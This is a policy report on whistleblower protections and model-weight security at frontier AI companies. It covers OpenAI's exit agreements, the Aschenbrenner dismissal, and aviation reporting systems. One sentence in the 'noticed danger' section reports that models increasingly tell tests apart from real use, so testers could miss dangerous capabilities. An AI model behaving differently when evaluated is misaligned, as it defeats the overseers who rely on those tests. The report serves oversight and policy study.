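# Whistleblower Protections and Security Standards in the Oversight of Frontier AI

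## How insider reports and security standards are meant to reduce catastrophic risk

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed whistleblower protections and security standards to help oversee frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Whistleblower protections forbid employers from punishing insiders who report wrongdoing or danger. Security standards specify how well a company should protect its trained models from theft. Both are meant to reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or very large damage, for example from a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

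RAND (2024), a US research organisation, defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development, though statutes set their own thresholds. Developers of such models include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main product of training is a set of model weights, terabytes of learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Someone who copies the weights can therefore run the model without paying to train it.

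### What outsiders can see before a release

Developers know which data they used, which safety problems came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests. Much of this information never leaves the company, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. There are good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property and the model's security. Leading companies also run internal systems that are more capable than any they release, so an outside researcher who tests a released product may be testing a weaker system.

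Outsiders don't know how long a new capability typically stays hidden. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that companies announce a capability roughly three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to wait longer once their best systems can automate much of their research, which would leave a few dozen people to determine whether the newest system is safe.

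A government can order companies to disclose more, but it then depends on what the companies say about themselves, which insiders can contradict. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter published in June 2024 by thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers, argued that without effective government oversight, such employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. Six of the thirteen withheld their names, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI.

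### From a noticed danger to a decision

Whistleblower protection can reduce catastrophic risk only if someone notices a danger, is willing to report it, has a channel for doing so, and reaches a body that can judge the report and has the power to act on it.

Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators, argue that employees can detect risks far better than a regulator could, because the technology changes quickly and few people outside the companies understand it. They cite figures from other industries, where whistleblowers expose 40% of fraud and internal audits only 16.5%. The comparison is imperfect because fraud breaks the law and usually leaves records that an investigator can check, while a dangerous model may break no law and leave only a disputed test result. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often,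 so even a company's own testers could miss a dangerous capability.

Legal protection mainly affects the second link, willingness to report. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an employee who suffers retaliation (dismissal, demotion, loss of equity or other harm because of a report) can typically sue or file a complaint with a government agency, and may win compensation or their old job back. The remedy comes after the harm, and frontier AI employees have a lot to lose in the meantime. Ganz and Koch give median pay for engineers at Anthropic as about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity, based on self-reported figures. Existing statutes do not explicitly mention equity, though under case law an employee could probably recover it. Foreign staff whose visas depend on their employer also risk losing their right to stay in the country.

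Contracts can also discourage insiders from reporting. LawAI points out that a nondisclosure agreement can deter a potential whistleblower even where a court might refuse to enforce it, and OpenAI for a time made departing staff choose between giving up their vested equity and promising never to criticise the company. But the main deterrent, according to Ganz and Koch, is the belief that no one will act on the report. If they are right, a weak agency will keep people silent however well the statute protects them.

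LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law create a hotline or a designated government office for reports. This would give employees an obvious place to go and companies some assurance that the recipient can handle trade secrets safely. The recipient also needs enough technical knowledge to tell a serious finding from a badly designed test, so Ganz and Koch want every agency that takes AI reports to have in-house AI expertise or ready access to it. A ban on retaliation does not by itself allow anyone to stop a release, and Ganz and Koch consider an agency with the power to act as important as the protections themselves.

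Specialists disagree about how well these measures work in practice. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), multiple respondents considered whistleblower protections beneficial across all risk areas, partly as an early warning system. Several doubted their practical effect and pointed to past retaliation against whistleblowers in other fields.

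### Why stolen weights are a problem of their own

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself and runs the model on its own servers, so it can refuse requests, monitor use, ban accounts or withdraw the model. These controls don't work against someone who has a copy of the weights. Security standards are meant to prevent theft of the weights. RAND's five-level scale, for example, grades defences by the strength of the attacker they could withstand.

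Nobody can recall stolen weights, just as nobody can fully recall weights that a developer has published. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites can take down public copies of an open-weight model but cannot reach the copies people have already stored. A thief can also remove the safeguards that developers add by training a model to refuse harmful requests. Researchers have shown on open-weight models that further training on harmful examples can undo this. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that a thief could redistribute the model without its safeguards at scale.

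Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND does count at least one leak, arguably two, that irreversibly released one of the most capable models of its time, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. The argument for strong security therefore rests mainly on what a theft would make possible.

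The harm a stolen model could do depends partly on how far closed models are ahead of open ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year. If that holds, a thief gets a capability only some months before anyone could download it. This reduces the harm, though those months could matter a great deal if the model helps with weapons. Thiergart (2025), co-lead of a task force on the highest of RAND's security levels, gives another reason to protect models in the talk *Security*, one that applies even when rivals have caught up. She argues that once AI systems do most AI research, evenly matched rivals have a steeply growing incentive to sabotage each other, and a company that loses even weeks might never make up the time.

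Security also affects the race between developers. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could erase years of technological advantage and make race dynamics worse. The reasoning is that a company can use part of its lead for testing only if rivals can't quickly copy its work. Kokotajlo used to think that announcing a leader's milestones would make rivals race harder, but he now thinks they race about as hard as they can anyway. He still wants model weights kept from terrorists.

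Stronger security also slows development. In the interview *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo recounts that security experts at major developers assume the Chinese state has already penetrated their companies, and that the measures that might work would slow the companies down relative to competitors. This account is second-hand, and none of these claims about racing is based on measurement, but it illustrates why a company acting alone may underinvest in security and why a standard that binds all competitors could change that incentive.

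### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are invented. They show how the size of the informed group and the willingness of its members combine.

Suppose that *n* people know of a danger and each independently reports it with probability *p*. The chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 20 people at 5% each, that chance is about 64%. If better protection raises each person's probability to 10%, it rises to about 88%. If secrecy rules instead cut the group to five people at 5% each, it falls to about 23%. Each of those five would need a reporting probability of nearly 19% to bring the chance back to 64%.

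Employees are unlikely to decide independently whether to report a problem, because they hold the same company's shares, sign the same contracts and see what happens to the first person who complains. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes how employees may censor themselves when they all benefit from a model's deployment or a rising company valuation, and when they fear breaching confidentiality agreements. If 20 employees each had an independent 5% chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would be 64%. Suppose instead there is an even chance that the climate is so hostile that nobody reports, and otherwise each reports independently with probability 10%. The average is still 5% per person, but the chance of at least one report drops to 44%. If all 20 always decide alike, it is 5%, the same as for one person.

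A report also does not guarantee a response. If the receiving agency judged half of such reports correctly and could act on half of those, the original 64% would fall to 16%.

Whether security cuts the group that knows of a danger from 20 people to five depends on what the company is protecting. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) covers the techniques behind a model, which can leak in a conversation. Its higher security levels require increasingly strict compartmentalisation, so that fewer people have complete knowledge. Thiergart warns that the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much. By contrast, most staff who use a model's weights don't need to read them in full, RAND notes, so a company can let people work with the model through interfaces that resist copying. A tester can then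 discover that a model is dangerous without being able to copy its weights, and the company can guard the weights closely without shrinking the group that knows of the danger.

### Three questions for any whistleblower law

A protected disclosure is a report that meets the law's requirements for who makes it, what it is about, and who receives it. A whistleblower whose report fails any one of these requirements may have no protection.

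Whistleblower statutes usually start with employees. Ganz and Koch would extend protection to contractors, former employees, board members and the outside firms that test models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that US protections are generally stronger for public-sector than private-sector staff, while private companies build most of the large models.

The second question is whether a law protects only reports of lawbreaking or also reports of danger. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model, after a little manipulation, offers extremely effective help in making bioweapons, and whose company releases it anyway. If the release breaks no law, California's general whistleblower statute does not protect a report about it. Illinois law and the rules for federal employees also cover reports of a "substantial and specific danger", even where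 nobody has broken a law. This test fits AI better, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an employee may struggle to meet it, because the nature and timing of AI risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. One proposal it cites would protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Safety researchers may also lack protection because reporting problems is part of their job, and Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that such reports are not protected disclosures.

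*Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* divides the possible recipients of insider reports into the employer, a government body and the public. Trade secret law already favours reporting to the government. LawAI explains that since 2016 a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosures about dangers that break no law.

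Public disclosure is the most contested form of reporting. The signatories of the 2024 letter said they should be free to go public until an adequate confidential process exists. Ganz and Koch advise against writing such a right into US law because it would have no precedent there. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a competitor's weights by hiring the right employee, and that published details of a dangerous capability could help others reproduce it. A confidential government channel avoids much of this risk if the office receiving the reports can keep them secure.

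## Two disputes at OpenAI: exit agreements and a security memo

Two disputes at OpenAI became public within a few weeks of each other in 2024. The first was about exit agreements that tied departing employees' equity to a promise not to criticise the company. The second was about OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had warned its board that the company's secrets were too easy to steal. The exit agreements are a fairly simple case of a company paying for silence. Aschenbrenner's case is harder to judge, because OpenAI says it was enforcing confidentiality that good security requires.

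### The exit agreements

Equity in AI companies vests in instalments over several years, and employees normally keep vested equity when they leave. OpenAI's exit paperwork asked departing employees to give up legal claims against the company and to accept a non-disparagement agreement, which is a promise not to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the clause, which covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" made to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. Former OpenAI employee William Saunders points out in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that such a clause can forbid true statements that reveal nothing private.

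Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, saw the exit agreement. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as writing that it lasted for life and that even acknowledging its existence was a breach. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because they had no complaints or because they had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only seven people who had publicly said they were free of the terms.

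One of the seven was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI and refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million in vested equity at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Vox then obtained leaked company documents, and Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to former employees' equity. The signatures show that the threat had approval at the top of the company, though they don't prove that Altman had read the provision.

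OpenAI backed down on 23 May. It told former employees in a memo that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. CNBC reported that it also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and to release former employees from existing ones, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to criticise the employee. "We are sorry for the distress this has caused," said Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

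It is unclear how many people the release covered. Bloomberg said it covered "a majority" of past employees. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout*, an online discussion of the affair, noted that nobody had confirmed that every former employee received the memo, and that anyone still bound by the agreement couldn't say so. Some former employees have since felt free to criticise the company. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court to accept a brief accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots (Fortune, 2025).

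OpenAI never cancelled anyone's equity, but this is a weaker defence than it may seem, because anyone silenced by the threat of cancellation would have kept their shares.

### Why shares give an employer more leverage than salary

A private company has more control over the shares its employees own than over salaries it has already paid, because employees can't sell the shares on a stock exchange. OpenAI warns that unapproved transfers break its rules and may invalidate the equity. Its staff have therefore depended on tender offers, in which the company arranges for investors to buy employees' shares at a set price. OpenAI had held three tender offers by June 2024, the first in mid-2021, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars in shares* (2024).

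This gave OpenAI a second source of leverage, which the May memo did not remove. Under the exit agreement, leavers who did not sign would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events". Sellers also had to comply with all company policies, "as determined by OpenAI". A former employee could therefore own shares worth millions and have no way to sell them. OpenAI told CNBC that it had offered all "eligible" current and former staff a chance to sell at the same price, regardless of what they had signed. That may well be accurate about past sales, but the contract still let the company exclude people.

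OpenAI also limited how much each person could sell. In at least two rounds, the limit was $10 million for current employees and $2 million for former ones. If the share price stayed constant and OpenAI held one sale a year, a current employee with $6 million in shares could sell everything in the first round, while a former employee with the same amount would need three rounds and would have to stay on good terms with OpenAI throughout.

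Another clause allowed OpenAI to buy back a former employee's units at fair market value "at any time and in its sole and absolute discretion". Some former employees were alarmed because they had been required to report a fair market value of $0 to the US tax authority when they first received the units. They asked whether OpenAI could now take them for nothing. OpenAI said it had never required a repurchase at that price.

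The possibility that the company would block a share sale can affect an employee's decision to speak out, even if the employee thinks it unlikely. A hypothetical employee with $2 million in shares and a 10% chance of being blocked from selling them would face an expected loss of $200,000 from speaking out. A real employee could estimate this loss only by guessing how the company will behave years later.

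OpenAI said it handled sales by current staff first to avoid delays. It said former employees who had joined competitors sold separately because the law requires a company to share certain information with everyone in the same offer. That information had included detailed financial data and unannounced deals with Microsoft. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but that private companies generally keep a lot of discretion over repurchases.

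OpenAI also changed its stock sale rules later in June 2024. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies, will treat current and former employees the same* (2024) reports that the company set the same sales limit for everyone, let former staff who worked for competitors take part in sales, and promised not to force buybacks. Current employees would still get priority if people wanted to sell more shares than investors had agreed to buy.

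A share sale to the Japanese investor SoftBank that December tested the new rules. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* (Goldman, 2024), about 400 people could each sell up to $10 million in shares. SoftBank had agreed to buy $1.6 billion of the $2 billion that was eligible. If people offered more shares than SoftBank would buy, current employees could still sell their full $10 million, and former employees were guaranteed at least $2 million, which had previously been their limit. OpenAI made both sets of changes voluntarily after press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues want federal law to name the loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

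### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Kokotajlo was also among the thirteen signatories of *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the open letter of 4 June 2024. Eleven of them worked or had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested pay.
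- Current and former employees should have a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

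The fourth request is the most far-reaching, but the signatories accepted that employees should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. Saunders, who signed the letter, gives the example of an employee who reports a concern, gets no reply within the 30 days company policy allows, and then speaks to a reporter, revealing as little as she can. He would not defend an employee who skips an existing channel and posts technical secrets online.

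Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signatories offered few specific allegations. Kokotajlo's only concrete complaint in the accompanying press coverage was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggested that confidentiality agreements may have prevented the signatories from saying more. The letter is therefore good evidence that some employees felt unable to speak, but weak evidence of any particular danger.

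OpenAI replied that it agreed on the need for rigorous debate. The Decoder reported that the company already had an anonymous integrity hotline and had recently formed a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. Neither met the request for an independent recipient outside the company.

In the same month, one or more anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The complaint relied on SEC Rule 21F-17, which prohibits companies from impeding reports of possible securities violations to the agency. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* lists four problems that the whistleblowers' lawyers described. The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent to give confidential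 information to federal authorities, so they would have had to tell the company before reporting it. Employees also had to keep the agreements' terms secret and waive the financial awards that Congress offers to whistleblowers.

OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protects employees' rights, Legal Dive reported. The complaint became public in July, when Senator Chuck Grassley's office shared a letter about it with the press, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Grassley (2024) then asked Altman whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities. A very low number of requests could mean either that staff had nothing to report or that the rule had deterred them from asking.

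In The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say*, the whistleblowers' lawyer said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the newspaper could not determine whether the agency had opened an investigation. Even a successful complaint would have helped only partly, because the SEC enforces only securities law.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's security memo

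Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In a June 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said he had written a memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or the most important technical secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the company's leaders, then sent it to members of the board a few weeks later, after what he described as a major security incident. He said that the leadership was unhappy about this and that the human resources department gave him a formal warning.

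OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said the leak was a brainstorming document about future safety and security measures, which he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing what he thought was sensitive. He also said the company had told him that the security memo was why it was dismissing him rather than just warning him.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that the company disagreed with his description of its security. Both sides agree that he shared a document outside the company, but they disagree about whether OpenAI would have dismissed someone else for doing so, which only the company's internal records could settle.

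The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging early in 2023. The hacker took details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed their work, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because no customer data had been stolen and they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. OpenAI said it had dealt with the intrusion and informed the board before Aschenbrenner joined.

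The public therefore learned of the intrusion more than a year after OpenAI's staff did. The delay shows that outsiders had no way to check Aschenbrenner's warning or OpenAI's reassurances. The intrusion does not prove that he was right about the weights, since the hacker never came close to reaching them.

### How leak controls can expose people who report

Security measures against theft can conflict with whistleblowing. A company that worries about theft will record who opens each file, limit access to those who need it and watch for unusual copying or messages to outsiders. An employee gathering evidence for a regulator may do the very things these measures are meant to detect. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* describes the balance between meaningful disclosures and legitimate trade secrets as one of the significant trade-offs that legislators face.

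Compartments also make an anonymous reporter easier to identify. Suppose a regulator asks a company about an alarming test result. If strict compartments have cut the number of people with access to it from 200 to eight, managers may be able to guess the source from who had raised the matter before. A hotline that removes names from reports would not help much, because the content of the report would still narrow the search to a small team.

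Controls on model weights threaten whistleblowers less than controls on research ideas do. Weight files are so large that a company can stop many attempts to copy them by limiting how much data leaves its servers, without reading anyone's messages. But a valuable research idea may fit on two pages, as may a report about a dangerous model, so controls strict enough to catch the idea would probably catch the report. The 2023 intruder stole information of this kind from a forum where employees talked to each other. Closing the forum would have protected the ideas but also removed a place where staff could compare their worries.

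Aschenbrenner's case adds a difficulty because his concern was security, and a detailed public account of weak defences would help attackers. The board was a sensible recipient for such a memo, but he says he got a warning for sending it there.

### Reporting channels that can keep secrets

Protecting some kinds of information more strictly than others can reduce the conflict. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a competitor copy a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions or safety work that gives no competitive advantage. His example is a company whose staff openly say among themselves that they don't care whether their AI system makes fair decisions. An employee could reveal this without explaining how the system works.

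The distinction works well for an example like that, but it is harder to apply to Aschenbrenner's brainstorming document. He thought he had removed the sensitive parts, but OpenAI treated the document as a leak. If the company alone decides what counts as a trade secret, an employee can't know in advance which disclosures are safe. Either someone outside the company would have to decide, or employees would need a recipient to whom they could send the whole document.

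Saunders proposes such a recipient. An employee's anonymous report would go at the same time to every board member, any relevant regulator and a technical expert in a government body without regulatory powers. Where no suitable regulator exists, an independent organisation would receive the report and have to keep the company's secrets. That organisation could say publicly that it had received several serious concerns about a company, without giving details. The public would then know that something might be wrong, but not whether the organisation had judged the evidence well.

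Intelligence agencies have long faced a similar problem because their staff can't lawfully take classified information to a newspaper. The US Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 gives them a route to Congress. An employee takes an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass a credible complaint to the intelligence committees in Congress, whose members and staff can handle classified information. A similar process for AI could use secure systems and vetted officials with technical training.

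An American case also shows how such a channel can fail. In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent. The acting director of national intelligence did not forward it within seven days, after government lawyers advised that the law did not require him to. Congress learned of the complaint from the inspector general, who wrote to the committees himself. It received the text in late September, after public pressure.

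Saunders's design would avoid this failure, because no recipient could withhold the report from the others. It would not stop a company from using its access logs to work out who sent the report. To prevent that, a law or company policy would also have to forbid attempts to identify the sender, and someone outside the company would need to be able to check compliance. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) suggest changes to the pending federal bill, including changes to reporting channels.

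### What companies changed afterwards

OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. This lets employees read the terms before they have a problem and lets outsiders compare the policy with the company's contracts. The comparison matters because, during the dispute over exit agreements, OpenAI had cited a policy that protected whistleblowers while its contracts, according to the SEC complaint, restricted them.

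The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that Karl Koch founded to support employees of frontier developers, campaigned in 2025 for companies to publish their internal whistleblowing policies. That July, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, reviewed seven AI companies for its AI Safety Index. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and noted that the company did so after the press exposed its non-disparagement terms. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI received a C. These grades cover many other safety practices, so they are a weak measure of how well a company treats whistleblowers.

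A published policy is also limited evidence of how a company behaves. An outsider would learn more from how many reports the company received, how long it took to answer them and what later happened to the careers of the people who made them. If there were only a few reports, publishing these details could identify those people, but an independent reviewer could examine the cases in confidence and publish only general findings.

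### The contested dismissal of January 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies discriminating against anyone.

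Sayidali and colleagues treat the case as part of a pattern, though they concede that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation. One of them, Koch, runs an organisation that campaigns for stronger protections. The short interval between the employee's objections and dismissal justifies a closer look, but it fits both accounts, since an employer can use an unrelated complaint as a pretext and an employee who has raised safety concerns can also have committed misconduct.

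An investigator would want to know when the male employee's complaint reached the company, who decided to pursue it and whether OpenAI had dismissed other executives over similar findings. OpenAI's account would be more plausible if the complaint came before her objections and the company followed its usual procedure, while her account would be more plausible if managers began looking for complaints only after she had objected. A court or regulator could examine these questions without creating a security risk, because answering them doesn't require access to model weights or technical secrets.

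## Aviation: confidential reporting and the Boeing whistleblowers

Since 2000, a statute known as AIR21 has protected American aviation workers from their employers and provided a legal procedure for disputed dismissals like this one. Aviation has also had a confidential system for reporting mistakes and hazards since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which gives people some protection from their regulator. Congress extended AIR21's protection to aircraft manufacturers' staff only after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed.

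### Why NASA receives the reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had an incident that foreshadowed the fatal crash of TWA Flight 514 that December, but United shared the information only within the company. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, started a national reporting programme in May 1975.

A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is admitting a mistake for which the FAA can suspend the pilot's licence. *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, published by AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, quotes the FAA as recognising that its enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the reporting programme. The FAA therefore asked NASA, the US space and aeronautics agency, to run the programme as a neutral third party. NASA employs specialists in human error and cannot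 punish pilots. It began taking reports in April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, dispatchers, mechanics and drone operators all file reports. Two analysts screen each report within five working days. They group reports about the same event and may phone a reporter for clarification. A strip at the top of the form carries the reporter's name and address and the date of receipt. NASA returns the strip to the reporter, deletes its copy of those details and destroys the original report. The reports that analysts study in depth go into a public database with all identifying details removed.

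The reporter may later need the strip to claim immunity. If the FAA finds that the reporter broke an aviation rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA had not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
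- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they should have known about it.

The immunity covers only FAA penalties. An airline that learns of the mistake in some other way can still discipline the pilot.

### What happens to 100,000 reports a year

The system received about 400 reports a month when it began and about 8,800 a month in 2023 (106,087 for the year). AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, puts the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. These totals are a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, because they also depend on how much people fly and how willing they are to report. Reports to NASA fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic reduced air travel. AIN also describes a charter-industry safety group that saw regulatory violations fall from six in January 2025 to none in June. The group suggested several explanations, including that employees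 had participated less in its reporting programme.

When analysts spot a hazard, they send an alert to whoever can fix it. NASA issued 7,436 alerts between 1976 and the end of 2023, about one for every 278 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X so that pilots would not mistake an area of pavement for part of the taxi route. Another alert led the FAA to find that two of its charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern and to arrange a correction.

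NASA selected these examples itself. They are good evidence that reports lead to repairs, but they don't show how many accidents the repairs prevented. NASA has no authority to correct hazards, so it relies on airports, airlines and the FAA to act.

### How AIR21 handles retaliation

A confidential report to NASA doesn't protect a mechanic from being fired for complaining to her employer about a skipped inspection. Congress addressed that problem in the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21). The law originally protected employees of airlines and their contractors who reported violations of air safety rules to their employer or the federal government.

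An employee has 90 days after learning of the retaliation to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department. OSHA counts dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, intimidation and reassignments that harm promotion prospects as retaliation. Under a Labor Department rule in the Federal Register (2003), OSHA can investigate only if the employee makes an initial case that the report contributed to the punishment. Even then, it must drop the matter if the employer can already prove that it would have taken the same action without the report. Otherwise, OSHA has 60 days from receiving the complaint to hear the employer's side and investigate.

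To win, the employee must show that the report was probably a "contributing factor" in the employer's decision, which, according to National Law Review, means a factor that affected the outcome in any way, alone or with others. Suspicious timing, hostility to the report or harsher treatment than colleagues received can help prove this. The employer can then escape liability only if it proves by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action without the report.

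Suppose an airline dismisses the mechanic for lateness two weeks after her complaint. She only has to show that her complaint probably played some part in the decision, for example because her manager brought it up when making it. She doesn't have to prove that the airline invented the lateness. The airline could still win by showing that it had dismissed other mechanics with the same attendance record who had never complained. In a dispute like the one over the safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, this test would put much of the burden on the company, which holds most of the records.

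If the employee wins, the Labor Department can order the employer to reinstate them with back pay and compensation for other losses. Either side can ask for a full hearing before an administrative law judge at the department, then appeal to the department's review board and then to a federal appeals court.

A decision can take a long time. In one case described by the U.S. Department of Labor, an employee complained in November 2007 that his employer had dismissed him for reporting dangerous violations to the FAA. OSHA's initial finding in his favour came in April 2010, more than 29 months later. One case can't show how long complaints usually take, but the 60-day limit evidently doesn't guarantee a quick decision. An AI researcher who waited that long might win a case about a model the company had already replaced. A pending federal bill on AI whistleblowers would send complaints through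 the same Labor Department process.

### What Boeing employees reported

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March, killing 157. Both aircraft were 737 MAXs with a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Aviation experts believe faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on both flights. The system then pushed the nose down again each time the pilots raised it.

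The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) collects the accounts of seven engineers and managers from Boeing, the FAA and the engine maker GE Aviation. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, relying heavily on those accounts. Some of the claims have independent support, while others depend on one person's memory.

Curtis Ewbank, a Boeing flight-deck engineer, recommended that the MAX include synthetic airspeed, a feature whose monitors can detect false data from the type of sensor that fed MCAS. Boeing had used the feature on its 787 but left it off the MAX. Ewbank says he left in protest in 2015 after a manager told him, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." He later returned, and filed an internal ethics complaint in April 2019, after both crashes. MCAS's reliance on one sensor and the MAX's lack of synthetic airspeed are well established.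 The manager's remark, and Ewbank's view that Boeing put cost and pilot training ahead of safety, rest on his own account.

Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, described "relentless schedule pressure", a shortage of skilled workers and many quality defects. He believes these conditions could have caused faults in the aircraft's electrical systems. But Indonesian investigators named the flawed design of MCAS as the chief cause of the Lion Air crash. Pierson's description of the factory may be accurate even if the conditions there did not cause the accidents.

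The report with the best independent support concerned the 787. In 2009 Martin Bickeboeller, a senior engineer at Boeing, complained internally that wings and fuselage sections from suppliers did not meet company and FAA requirements. He says Boeing then removed him from the programme and gave him poor performance reviews. He took his concerns to the FAA in 2014, and the agency confirmed the supplier problems and issued a corrective action plan. In October 2021 he complained to the FAA again, this time about repeat violations. By then Boeing had halted 787 deliveries because of production defects, some of them in parts from the same suppliers. The FAA's findings support his technical complaint, but his claim of retaliation rests mainly on his own account.

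### Warnings inside the regulator

Reporting a concern to the FAA did not guarantee a response, because the agency's own engineers had trouble getting their managers to act. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, says managers overruled a specialist who wanted Boeing to put the 787's lithium-ion battery in a vented steel enclosure. After battery fires, the FAA grounded the 787 and required such an enclosure before the aircraft could fly again.

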